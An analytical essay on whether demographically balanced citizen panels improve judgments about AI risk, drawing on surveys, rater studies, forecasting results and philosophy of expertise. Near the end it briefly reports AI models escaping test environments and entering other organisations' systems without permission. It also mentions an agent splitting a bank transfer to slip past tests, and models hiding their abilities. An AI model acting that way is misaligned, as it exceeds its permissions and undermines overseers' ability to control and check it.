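American women are less likely than American men to expect AI to benefit the country, and the gap is wider among AI experts than among the public. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares two surveys from 2024, one of 5,410 adults and one of 1,013 experts drawn from the authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences. Among the public, 22% of men and 12% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women did.

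If women were warier only because they knew less about AI, the gap should shrink among experts. But the gap among experts may partly reflect their fields, since the conferences ranged from engineering and business to ethics and identity, and more of the women may have come from the ethics conferences. Female experts were still more optimistic than men in the general public, so a panel that invites a woman from the AI field to offset her male colleagues' optimism will probably get someone more optimistic than the average man.

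Experts' trust in companies varied with where they worked. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private firms. The two groups had similar confidence in the government, so the academics were not simply more distrustful in general. People in industry may see safety work that outsiders don't, or they may be reluctant to think badly of the firms that pay them. People who distrust companies may also prefer to work elsewhere.

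### The size of the gaps

Gender explains only about 2% of the variation in the public's answers about AI's effect on the country, despite a gender gap of ten percentage points. Among the experts, it explains about 6%.

Surveys that publish standard deviations allow the same calculation for ratings. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* compares men and women on nine kinds of anxiety, including fear that machines will revolt. "Technoparanoia" in the table is that paper's name for one of its scales. *Exploring perceived AI substitution in future accounting frameworks* reports general anxiety about AI among 512 people.

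| Judgment | Groups | Answers | Between-group share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the US (public) | Men, women | 22%, 12% | 2% |
| AI will be good for the US (experts) | Men, women | 63%, 36% | 6% |
| Little or no confidence in AI companies (experts) | Universities, private firms | 60%, 39% | 4% |
| Anxiety about AI (accounting study) | Women, men | 3.47, 3.22 | 3% |
| Technoparanoia | Women, men | 3.49, 3.27 | 1% |
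| Fear of a machine revolt | Women, men | 3.10, 2.95 | 0.4% |

*Artificial intelligence anxiety, digital well-being, and future career concerns*, a study of engineering and IT students in Jordan, found that gender explained slightly more of the variation in anxiety about AI, about 5%. The direction of the gap also varies. In the survey that asked about a machine revolt, men were more anxious than women about losing jobs to AI and about interacting with it.

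Combining several demographic categories does not help much in predicting how people judge AI risk. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) reanalysed the answers of 5,255 people from Pew's public survey, using a statistical method that sorted people into four classes by their whole pattern of answers. The most alarmed class, 29% of the sample, mostly chose "extremely concerned" for every danger listed. The least concerned class made up 11%. Rafe and colleagues then tried to predict each person's class from ten characteristics, including age, gender, education, income, ethnicity, region and political party.

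The model predicted poorly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.025. This statistic measures how much the predictors improve the model's fit, and 0 means no improvement. It tends to be lower than the share of variance explained, but 0.025 is still low. Education, which assemblies often balance among their members, made no significant difference.

Some demographic categories were associated with which class respondents fell into. Men had about twice the odds of women of being in the least concerned class rather than the largest class, which was moderately worried. Black respondents had 40% higher odds than white respondents of being in the most alarmed class. People over 65 were less likely than those aged 30 to 49 to be in either extreme class, which a comparison of averages could miss.

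Even so, a large panel of only men or only women would probably include people from both extremes. Suppose 14% of men and 7% of women belong to the least concerned class, which roughly fits these results. A panel of 40 randomly chosen women would then have a 95% chance of including at least one member of that class. Sex matters more on a panel of eight, where the chance would be 44% if all were women and 70% if all were men.

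### What the jobs experiment shows

The closest look at why women see more risk is a January 2026 study by Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues, described by Caltech. They surveyed 3,049 Americans and Canadians in November 2023. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*, participants rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that the risks of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, outweigh its benefits for themselves and their communities. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is plausible for such a scale, gender would explain about 1% of the variation.

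One of the two explanations the researchers tested was that women dislike risk more than men do. They measured this by offering a choice between a certain $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. Both options are worth $1,000 on average, so taking the certain money shows a dislike of risk rather than a different estimate of the odds. More women than men took the certain money. Men and women who preferred the gamble rated AI about equally risky, and the gap appeared only among those who took the certain money.

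That last result is hard to explain by dislike of risk alone. If that accounted for the whole gap, cautious men and cautious women should have agreed too. Perhaps the women who took the certain money were more cautious than the men who did, a difference that a single yes-or-no choice can't measure. Or something else may also have contributed to the gap.

The other explanation was that women are more exposed to AI, since they hold more of the clerical and administrative jobs it may replace. The researchers used education as a rough measure of exposure, assuming that graduates can adapt more easily, and people without degrees did see more risk. But exposure as measured here can't fully explain the gap either, because women saw more risk than men at each level of education. Fortune (2026) adds that the gap held both for people whose jobs AI complements and for people whose jobs it may automate.

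In an experiment, the researchers then described a company considering generative AI and varied the chance that the technology would create more jobs than it destroyed. When the chance was 30%, women's support for adoption averaged 2.63 out of 5 and men's 2.98. When a net gain in jobs was certain, the gap disappeared. In Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men*, Magistro said the gap "really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty".

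Most of this gap looks like a difference in values. Men and women read the same probability, so if they believed it, they disagreed about whether a 30% chance was good enough, not about how likely the gain was. To that extent, balancing a panel by gender helps it decide how much risk is acceptable but doesn't help it estimate the risk.

Some of the gap may come from different experience. The scenario gave the odds of a net gain in jobs but didn't specify whose jobs would be lost. A payroll clerk might imagine losing her own job, while an electrician might imagine other people losing theirs. The 0-to-10 question was also about risks to "themselves and their communities", so the two could give different ratings and both be right. Averaging their ratings would hide what each knows about their own situation.

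Women may also use a different heuristic. When asked to describe AI's benefits in their own words, women were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than men to say they didn't know. People who don't know the benefits would be cautious about AI if they counted a benefit as zero until somebody demonstrated it. A panellist who applied that rule to a safety plan would give no credit for a promised test until she had seen a result. But the researchers did not test whether women use this rule more than men. Women may know less about the benefits because they use AI less, or they may be more willing to admit what they don't know.

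ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men* reports that women's support for regulation rose when job losses looked more likely, while men's barely changed. This may be another difference in reasoning, if women paid more attention to the evidence. It could equally be another difference in values, if more of the men had a fixed view of regulation.

### Is it really risk aversion?

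The evidence that women dislike risk more than men is weaker than commonly believed. *A Reconsideration of Gender Differences in Risk Attitudes* pooled 54 experiments with about 7,000 people that used the Holt-Laury method, in which people choose repeatedly between a safer and a riskier lottery as the odds change. Fewer than 10% of these experiments showed a gender difference, and the difference in the pooled data was negligible. Across the wider literature, differences were more common in tasks with a safe option and fixed probabilities. IZA World of Labor's *Gender differences in risk attitudes* also concludes that belief in the difference is stronger than the evidence for it.

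Real decisions about AI usually lack the safe option and fixed probabilities of a choice between $1,000 and a coin toss. Refusing to release a model has its own downsides, and nobody can tell a panel that a safety plan has exactly a 30% chance of failing. The gap between men and women in the experiment may therefore overstate how differently they would judge such a plan.

Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, object to treating men's lower concern as the norm. They used a British government survey of about 9,172 people from 2023 and 2024, in which 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. Worry about AI's effects on society predicted women's use better than men's. They think this pattern may be a reasonable response to documented harms, such as privacy leaks and biased outputs. That is possible, but a link between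 worry and use doesn't show whether the worried people judged the harms correctly.

Learning more about AI may narrow the gap between men's and women's beliefs about its risks, but not the gap in their choices about using it. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, surveyed 139 people, mostly graduate students in computing and data science at one American university. Technical education narrowed the gender gap in awareness of risks, but men remained more willing to adopt AI systems. A difference in values would explain this pattern, though the sample is small and unusual. The narrower gap in awareness also seems to conflict with the wide gender gap Pew found among experts, but Pew asked about AI's overall effect on the country, a question that mixes beliefs with values.

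### The white male effect

Researchers had debated a similar gap long before generative AI. In *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994) surveyed 1,275 white Americans and a little over 200 others about such risks. White women saw much more risk than white men did, but nonwhite men and women gave similar answers, and white men differed from everyone else. Because the gender gap did not appear in both groups, Flynn and colleagues looked to power, status and trust to explain it, rather than to women being more fearful by nature. People who control a technology and profit from it may find it easier to accept.

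Most white men did not differ much from other people, though. *Gender, race, and perceived risk* (Finucane, Slovic and colleagues, 2000) reports that the earlier result came mainly from the 30% of white men who judged risks to be extremely low. If these men rated a hazard two points lower than everyone else did, and the other 70% of white men agreed with everyone else, the average for white men would be 0.6 points lower. Replacing one white man on a panel with a woman would usually change nothing, because there is a 70% chance that he would have agreed with her as much as anyone else would.

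The legal scholar Dan Kahan thinks that worldview identifies the unusual men better than race and sex do. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) tested this with 1,800 people in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*. They measured whether participants favoured clear social ranks or equality, and whether they thought individuals or the community should secure people's welfare. White men who favoured both rank and individual responsibility were so sceptical of certain risks that they created the apparent effect. Kahan writes on the Cultural Cognition Project's website that these men make up less than a sixth of the population and that the effect disappears once their scepticism is taken into account.

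Kahan's explanation is identity-protective cognition, which means that people tend to adopt beliefs about risk that support their standing in a group. A man whose status comes from running a factory has a reason to doubt that factories are dangerous. If Kahan is right, the same men should worry more than others about dangers to their own way of life. In a later survey, they did worry more about gun restrictions, government regulation and privately owned drones, which is strong evidence against the idea that they are simply fearless. Kahan also stresses that everyone is prone to this, and that a belief isn't false just because a worldview influenced it.

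### Worldview and AI

Worldview does seem to predict attitudes to AI better than demographics do, but not in the way Kahan's results would suggest. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 American adults in 2021. They measured individualism, egalitarianism, general risk aversion and scepticism about technology. They then compared a statistical model that included these four values with one that relied on characteristics such as age, gender, ethnicity, income, job type and political orientation:

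| Attitude | Variation explained without the four values | With them |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 13% | 27% |
| AI will benefit society | 11% | 26% |
| AI needs careful management | 9% | 24% |
| Government should regulate AI | 8% | 20% |

Adding the values at least doubled the variation explained in each case. Part of that improvement is close to circular, because the measure of scepticism about technology included the statement "I am worried about where all this technology is leading", and agreeing with that nearly answers the question about AI. Even with all four values, about three quarters of the variation remained unexplained.

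Egalitarians, who tend to distrust other new technologies, were more supportive of AI. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have expected automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies. Risk-averse people also tended to support AI more, the opposite of what one would expect from the jobs experiment. The risk questions here were about everyday life, not money, and the analysis had controlled for scepticism about technology. "Risk aversion" probably covers several traits, which is another reason not to treat gender as a stand-in for it.

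Political outlook is also an inconsistent predictor of how people judge AI risk. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* found that more conservative people saw more risk in driverless cars and in medical diagnosis by AI. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also found conservatives warier of AI in general, but more supportive of its use in predictive policing and autonomous weapons. Adding conservatives to a panel might therefore make it more cautious about a medical system and less cautious about a police one. Party and ideology were also both among the predictors that explained little about who was alarmed in Rafe and colleagues' study.

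A more recent project comes closer to measuring how people think about AI. Borwein, Magistro, Alvarez and others asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how they thought AI would affect the economy, for example whether it would replace workers' skills or complement them. Such a belief resembles a perspective because it shapes whether a panellist asks who will lose their job to AI or who will do their job better with it. These beliefs were already correlated with political preferences. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that politicians could easily exploit the divisions.

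This is the best reason so far to think that balancing a panel politically could add cognitive diversity as well as disagreement about values. But if people adopt their party's account of AI out of loyalty, as identity-protective cognition would predict, members of a balanced panel may repeat their parties' arguments and do little investigating of their own. The survey can't show whether people chose their beliefs to match their politics or the other way round.

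How much someone worries about AI may also depend more on the person than on AI. Rafe and colleagues found that people in the most alarmed class also considered speeding, drunk driving and other local road dangers worse than people in the other classes did. They take this as support for the theory that people's worldviews shape how they see many hazards. A simpler possibility is that some people choose the strongest answer to any question. Either way, an alarmed panellist has not necessarily noticed something about AI that the others missed.

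### Catastrophic risk

Hardly any of this evidence concerns the risks that AI safety plans mainly address, such as an attack with a biological weapon or the loss of human control over an AI system. Pew's list of specific worries covered biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection and lost jobs, and the jobs experiment was about employment. The question about a machine revolt comes closest, and it produced the smallest gender gap in the table above. But it measured fear, which is different from an estimate of probability, since a person can be terrified of something she considers very unlikely.

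Many people also worry about such risks. In June 2026, GZERO Media (2026) described a poll in at least 15 countries, including India, Nigeria and the United States, in which loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common concerns, and many respondents named scenarios in which AI "takes control" as a major source of anxiety. Most of the demographic comparisons, however, use answers collected between 2021 and 2024.

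To find out whether groups judge catastrophic risk differently, researchers would have to ask people how likely a particular disaster is and, separately, how much risk of it they would accept. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) took a similar approach to another disputed question, whether AI systems will ever be able to feel and perceive, in a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers. The two groups differ in expertise as well as demographics, so their forecasts could be far apart.

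On average, the public put the probability that such a system would exist by 2034 at 36%, and the researchers put it at 34%. Forecasts within each group had a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points, so in a panel with equal numbers of both, group membership would explain about 0.1% of the variation in forecasts. But 41% of the public and 17% of the researchers agreed that developers should never choose to build such a system, and group membership would explain about 7% of the variation in answers to that question. If judgments of catastrophic risk follow the same pattern, mixing the two groups would change a panel's recommendations much more than its forecasts.

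## What can people outside the field notice about AI that experts miss?

People without scientific training have sometimes corrected specialists on matters of fact. In the best-known case, rain in May 1986 deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. The government restricted sheep sales there, at first for three weeks, because its scientists expected the contamination to fall quickly. They had relied on research into clay soils, which bind caesium, but the hills have acid, peaty soil, and the caesium kept passing into the grass. The government did not lift the last restrictions until 2012.

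The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers for *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992). In one experiment, scientists treated fenced plots with a mineral that absorbs caesium and compared the sheep grazing on them. The farmers objected that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition behind a fence, which would spoil the comparison. The scientists went ahead but later abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

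AIDS activists in the United States had more lasting influence. In *Impure Science* (1996), the sociologist Steven Epstein describes how they challenged the design of drug trials in the late 1980s. They knew that some patients shared their pills so that no one would get only a placebo. Patients also secretly took medicines that the trials banned, so rules meant to keep the data clean were corrupting it. The activists taught themselves virology and statistics, persuaded researchers to relax some of the rules, and eventually won seats on the committees that planned the trials.

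In both cases, people had experience of conditions that the specialists had only assumed. A woman who had run a hill farm could have warned the scientists about fences, but a man of the same age and schooling as the Cumbrian farmers who grew wheat in the lowlands could not have. Many of Epstein's leading activists were well-educated, white, middle-class men, like many of the researchers they criticised. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argue in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) that people like the Cumbrian farmers are experts without certificates on such questions, rather than lay people.

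Expertise of this kind is often rare. If one adult in a thousand had kept sheep on such hills, a random panel of 40 would have had only a 4% chance of including one, however well the organisers balanced it by age and sex.

### Does a lottery find what citizens know?

In *Random Selection, Democracy and Citizen Expertise*, Lever (2023) argues that choosing citizens by lot doesn't necessarily draw out their expertise. She criticises the philosopher Alexander Guerrero, who would replace elected legislatures with randomly selected ones, partly because he thinks ordinary citizens know things that politicians don't. Lever objects that the characteristics that organisers balance are a poor guide to differences in knowledge and belief. We can't tell how important a woman thinks her sex is just from knowing that she is a woman, and a sample balanced by sex may miss disagreements among women.

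Lever is also concerned that volunteers resemble one another, however the organisers weight the lottery. Acceptance rates average about 15% and fall below 4% for the larger assemblies.

Lever compares random assemblies with elected ones. A panel on AI would more often supplement a group of specialists, so her argument leaves open whether such a panel would add anything. She accepts that experience makes citizens sensitive to different strengths and weaknesses in their institutions, and that organisers can weight a lottery to hear more from particular groups. But she objects to the assumption that a lottery will find the right experience without anyone having to look for it.

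Even the right person needs a chance to influence what the panel discusses. The organisers of the 150-member French citizens' convention on climate recruited two people in deep poverty through a charity. Lever calls this "sheer tokenism" because nobody made sure that the two could explain what climate policies would mean for them.

*Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a similar problem on a citizens' jury about AI. About 20 Brussels residents considered an imaginary AI system that would ration electricity during shortages. They listed the households and values that should come first, and the conditions for protecting those values. Pop Stefanija and Heyman, who helped plan the jury, concluded that it let residents share what they knew but narrowed the problems they could raise. The Cumbrian farmers had criticised the design of the experiment itself,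 but a jury that has to rank households has little opportunity to make that kind of criticism.

### Do different people flag different outputs?

AI companies pay people to rate whether their models' output is safe. Such ratings can directly test whether people of different backgrounds notice different problems. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They removed 19 unreliable raters, leaving 104 of varied age, gender and ethnicity. They counted a rater as judging a conversation unsafe if the rater saw at least one problem in it, such as dangerous advice, bias or misinformation.

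In-house safety specialists labelled the conversations too, and they disagreed with the majority of the raters on 34% of them. The specialists alone considered about 105 conversations unsafe, and the majority alone about 14, so the majority missed more problems than the specialists did. But the specialists wrote the company's guidelines for raters, so some of the 105 may have broken rules that ordinary users would not care about.

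A majority vote is also a poor way to use what individuals notice. If one person in ten would spot a problem, a vote will almost always miss it, even though a panel of 40 has a 99% chance of including someone who sees it. Following up every complaint isn't practical either, because a third of all individual ratings were "unsafe", or about 34 per conversation. A panel therefore has to ask people for their reasons, since an "unsafe" rating alone contains nothing to check. The farmers in Cumbria, for example, told scientists specific things about sheep and fences that the scientists could have checked.

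Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, examined whether demographics help predict what an individual will object to. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. They used about 112,000 judgments by 5,002 Americans on whether online comments were toxic. Their basic model learned each person's habits from earlier judgments. They then added gender, age, education or sexual orientation to the model, and for comparison they also assigned people to groups at random.

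Adding demographic information did not significantly improve the model's score. For women, the model scored 62.23 out of 100 without it, 62.25 with their actual gender group and 62.41 with random groups. This is strong evidence that demographics add little once you know how a person judges. But an organiser choosing strangers for a panel doesn't know how they judge, and Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group averages can still be a useful starting point. They also expect demographics to matter more when comments attack groups that the raters belong to.

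### How much do demographics explain?

More recent work covers more countries and more kinds of output. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) reviewed 1,062 records and found only eight datasets that recorded both the raters' demographics and where they came from. For each dataset, they estimated each rater's overall strictness, adjusting for some items being worse than others. They then calculated how much of the variation in strictness was associated with age, gender and, where available, ethnicity, and how much with cultural zones, which group countries by values and history.

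| What people rated | Raters | Explained by demographics | Explained by cultural zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of AI images (DIVE) | 636 | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| Stereotypes in AI images (CulturalFrames) | 379 | 4.4% (not significant) | 18.4% |
| Chatbot conversations, many countries (PRISM) | about 1,300 | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| Chatbot conversations, US and India (DICES-990) | 119 | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| Average of all eight datasets | | 5.25% | 5.08% |

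The high figure for culture in CulturalFrames may be misleading, because raters from each culture judged a different set of images. All the percentages are shares of the differences in strictness between raters, which are only part of the total variation in ratings. If those differences made up 30% of the total, demographics would explain about 1.6% of the total. In surveys of attitudes to AI, differences between groups account for a similarly small share of the variation.

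A stricter group doesn't necessarily notice different things, though, since it could be objecting to the same outputs as another group, only more often. Saakyan and colleagues also looked for items that only one part of the world would consider unsafe. They divided countries into four quadrants by whether their people hold more traditional or more secular values and whether they give more weight to security or self-expression. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items probably looked unsafe to a majority in just one quadrant. With a stricter cut-off, the figure was about 3%.

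Some of these items may be due to chance, because there were often few raters per quadrant. Suppose five people from each of two quadrants rate an item that 20% of people in both would flag. By the criterion Saakyan and colleagues used, the item has a 9% chance of counting as culturally sensitive even though the quadrants don't differ. If 40% of people in both would flag it, the chance is 27%.

Of the 130 such items in the conversations rated in the US and India, however, 107 looked unsafe only to raters in the more traditional, security-minded quadrant and 23 only to raters in the other. Random error should have split them more evenly. But raters in the first quadrant may just have been stricter about everything, so even this result is weak evidence that raters in the two quadrants noticed different problems.

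Many of these disagreements are also about values. All five raters from one of the more traditional quadrants found an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church offensive, and none of the eight from a more secular quadrant did. Neither group had missed a fact. A company that sells a chatbot around the world needs to know about such differences, but they don't show that either group is better at judging whether a safety plan will work.

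### Experience compared with category

Saakyan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's moral values and individual rating habits predicted safety judgments better than demographics did. Specific experience may also be a better predictor than demographics. In *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops*, Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to rate how respectfully police officers and drivers in Los Angeles had spoken to each other. Five of the raters had worked in law enforcement, two had been arrested or imprisoned, and 20 had neither background. This background was the only characteristic that significantly predicted the ratings; age, gender and race did not.

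With 27 raters, the study could easily have missed moderate effects of age or race, and two people are far too few to represent everyone with an arrest record. It also does not establish which raters were right. Still, it shows that important differences can exist within demographic groups rather than between them. A panel balanced by age, sex and race might include no former police officers and nobody who had been to prison.

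The same is true of a study of red-teaming, which means trying to make an AI system misbehave in order to find its faults. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group that many Koreans regard as less able. From 117 volunteers, they chose people who could describe their own experience of this prejudice. The participants then tried to get language models to express it.

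The participants used their own experience of discrimination to work out where a model might be biased. The work also caused stress and made some of them think worse of their own group, though it gave them a greater sense of agency. Without a comparison group of graduates from Seoul, the study can't show how many of these biases other people would have missed. But it is a good example of relevant experience that ordinary quotas would overlook, since an assembly balanced by level of education would treat graduates of a prestigious university in Seoul and a regional one as interchangeable.

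Kim and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people rated the same conversation as more harmful when it stereotyped their own group. They treat this as evidence of expertise, but a harsher rating is not necessarily more accurate. In a more persuasive study they cite, medical professionals who joined the red-teaming of healthcare AI found serious clinical risks that the technical teams had overlooked. The professionals may have been outsiders to AI, but they were specialists in the work the system was supposed to do.

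### Do lay forecasts add anything?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how accurately people predict events, regularly compares the public with superforecasters, people who have excelled in forecasting tournaments. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives results from ForecastBench, the institute's test on questions about future events of many kinds. A forecast's error is the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% has an error of 0.25.

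The public's median forecast had an average error of 0.145, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters, even though each question had an average of 49 forecasters from the public and only eight superforecasters. Adding more members of the public would probably not close the gap, since 49 forecasts already average out most independent errors. Using the public's mean instead of its median raised the error to 0.159, which suggests that a minority of extreme forecasts caused much of the inaccuracy.

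The public's forecasts could still be useful if they erred in a different direction. By the diversity prediction theorem, an equal mixture of the two medians has an error of

(0.145 + 0.111)/2 − D²/4,

where D² is the average squared distance between the two medians. The mixture beats the superforecasters alone only if this is below 0.111, which requires D to be more than 0.26. The two groups would typically have to disagree by about 26 percentage points, which is a lot for the medians of two groups answering the same questions. A mixture that gave the public less weight could help at smaller distances, but it would also change the forecast less.

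Forecasts about AI show why the direction of the errors matters. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. But according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants underestimated progress in AI, especially the superforecasters. Language models scored much higher than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

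The pattern has continued. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and not by much.

The public's and the experts' forecasts therefore fell on the same side of the results, and giving the two equal weight would have been less accurate than using the experts' forecasts alone. The company leaders' forecasts mostly fell on the opposite side of the results from the experts'. On this record, the outsiders who would have improved the experts' forecasts of AI progress were the company leaders, who have a financial interest in it and whom few organisers would choose for their independence.

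Experts already disagree among themselves, so they don't need the public to supply disagreement either. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. A later round of the project, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked experts, superforecasters and the public about AI's effect on human society by 2040. Nobody can score those answers yet, and the public might do better on social effects than on technical progress.

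### Noticing, forecasting and explaining

Lay experience adds most when a panel has to notice harms in use, because people who deal with a system see failures that its developers don't. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming inside organisations, also stresses that affected people's experience often reveals overlooked harms. When a system treats demographic groups differently, demographics are a good guide to who has that experience. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women rated AI-generated images as more harmful than men did, both to themselves and to others. This may be because women were more sensitive to harm in the kinds of image that more often depicted them.

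Demographics are a weaker guide to who has experienced other harms. Older people see doctors more often, so they are more likely to have found invented treatments in their medical records, but many have never read those records. Nobody on a panel has lived through an AI-enabled attack. Experience can still help with the safeguards against such an attack, as the retired nurse's experience of ignored alarms did, but that experience is likely to come from a person's job.

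The public seems to contribute little to forecasting, and its contribution is shrinking. The median public forecast ranked 22nd on the institute's leaderboard in October 2025, behind several language models, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that by November 2026, specialised AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. A government that wants a probability can therefore get a better one elsewhere than from a panel of 40 citizens.

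Alexander considers it less clear how well AI forecasters handle conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another. Many questions about a safety plan are conditional, such as whether halving the company's testing time would make a serious accident more likely. Someone who has worked under such a deadline may know which checks staff skip first, and that knowledge is useful to a forecaster even if the person who has it can't turn it into a good probability. Age and sex are poor guides to who has this knowledge. Demographic mixing made only a small difference to the accuracy of crowds in earlier surveys, which gives no reason to expect a larger one here.

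Untrained people have least to offer in explaining technical mechanisms. The Cumbrian farmers could say how sheep would behave on a fenced plot, but they couldn't have worked out how caesium moves through peat. Epstein's activists did learn the science, but they took far longer than the four days of a typical assembly, and many were strongly motivated because their own lives depended on the trials. Of the categories organisers usually balance, education comes closest to identifying people who could follow a technical explanation. But a history degree won't help a panellist tell whether a company's tests would catch an AI agent that splits one large bank transfer into three small ones.

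## Can lay citizens tell whether an AI company deserves trust?

AI companies know far more about their models than outsiders do. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists recent cases in which models reached outside their test environments. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents too. A company that kept quiet about similar incidents would look safer than these three.

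A panel that assesses whether a safety plan is adequate must judge the company as well as the plan. If the company reports that its tests found no dangerous abilities, the panellists can't repeat the tests, and neither can most outside experts, because they don't have the same access to the model. Both groups have to decide how far to trust the company's report. Lay people may be at less of a disadvantage in making that decision than on technical questions.

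### What a non-expert can go by

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He calls a statement esoteric if the novice can't check it and exoteric if the novice can. If an AI company says "Our tests would catch a model that hides its abilities", the statement is esoteric for nearly everyone. If it says "We will publish the results before release", the statement becomes exoteric on the day of the release, because anyone can then check whether the results were published.

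Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use:

- how well each expert answers the other's arguments
- how many other experts agree with each
- what credentials and ratings each has earned from other experts
- what interests or biases each has
- how often each has been right before

An expert who rebuts every objection probably knows more than an opponent who leaves objections unanswered, but quick, smooth answers may only be a sign of good coaching. Research on lying supports this caution. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled experiments in which more than 24,000 people tried to tell lies from truth. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A panel should therefore give little weight to how sincere an executive seems.

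Goldman also shows that agreement between experts can be worthless. Suppose a company's safety team declares its safeguards adequate, and an outside auditor then agrees. The odds that the safeguards really are adequate, after both verdicts, are

prior odds × P(team approves | adequate) / P(team approves | inadequate) × P(auditor agrees | team approves, adequate) / P(auditor agrees | team approves, inadequate).

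Suppose the panel starts with a 50% probability that the safeguards are adequate, and the team approves 90% of adequate safeguards and 45% of inadequate ones. The team's approval doubles the odds, raising the probability to 67%. If the auditor repeats the team's verdict 95% of the time whether or not the safeguards work, its agreement adds no evidence and the probability stays at 67%. If the auditor runs its own tests, and agrees with the team's approval for 90% of adequate safeguards but only 30% of inadequate ones, its agreement raises the probability to 86%. So the panel needs to know how the auditor reached its verdict, and it can ask about that without understanding the tests.

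On interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for studies funded by drug companies. Companies may have funded research mainly on their more promising drugs, so bias needn't explain the whole gap. But a reader who knew only who funded each study would have had good reason to treat favourable conclusions from company-funded studies with more caution.

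Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. In 2001, few people could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. By checking predictions like this, a novice can learn which experts keep turning out to be right.

Elizabeth Anderson (2011) is more optimistic in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*. She proposes that citizens check whether scientists have relevant expertise, whether they have been honest, and whether they answer criticism and submit their work to other experts. She applies these criteria to global warming and concludes that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web could do the same. Yet American public opinion was far from the scientific consensus at the time, so people evidently don't always use the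 cues they have, or don't use them well.

Citizens can apply these ideas to a company by asking about its incentives, its track record, whether it keeps its promises, how open it is to inspection and how it treats critics. Two reports about OpenAI illustrate what they can learn this way, and a panellist can see why both matter without knowing any computer science. In July 2023, the company promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control much more capable AI. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received it. The same month, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those agreements.

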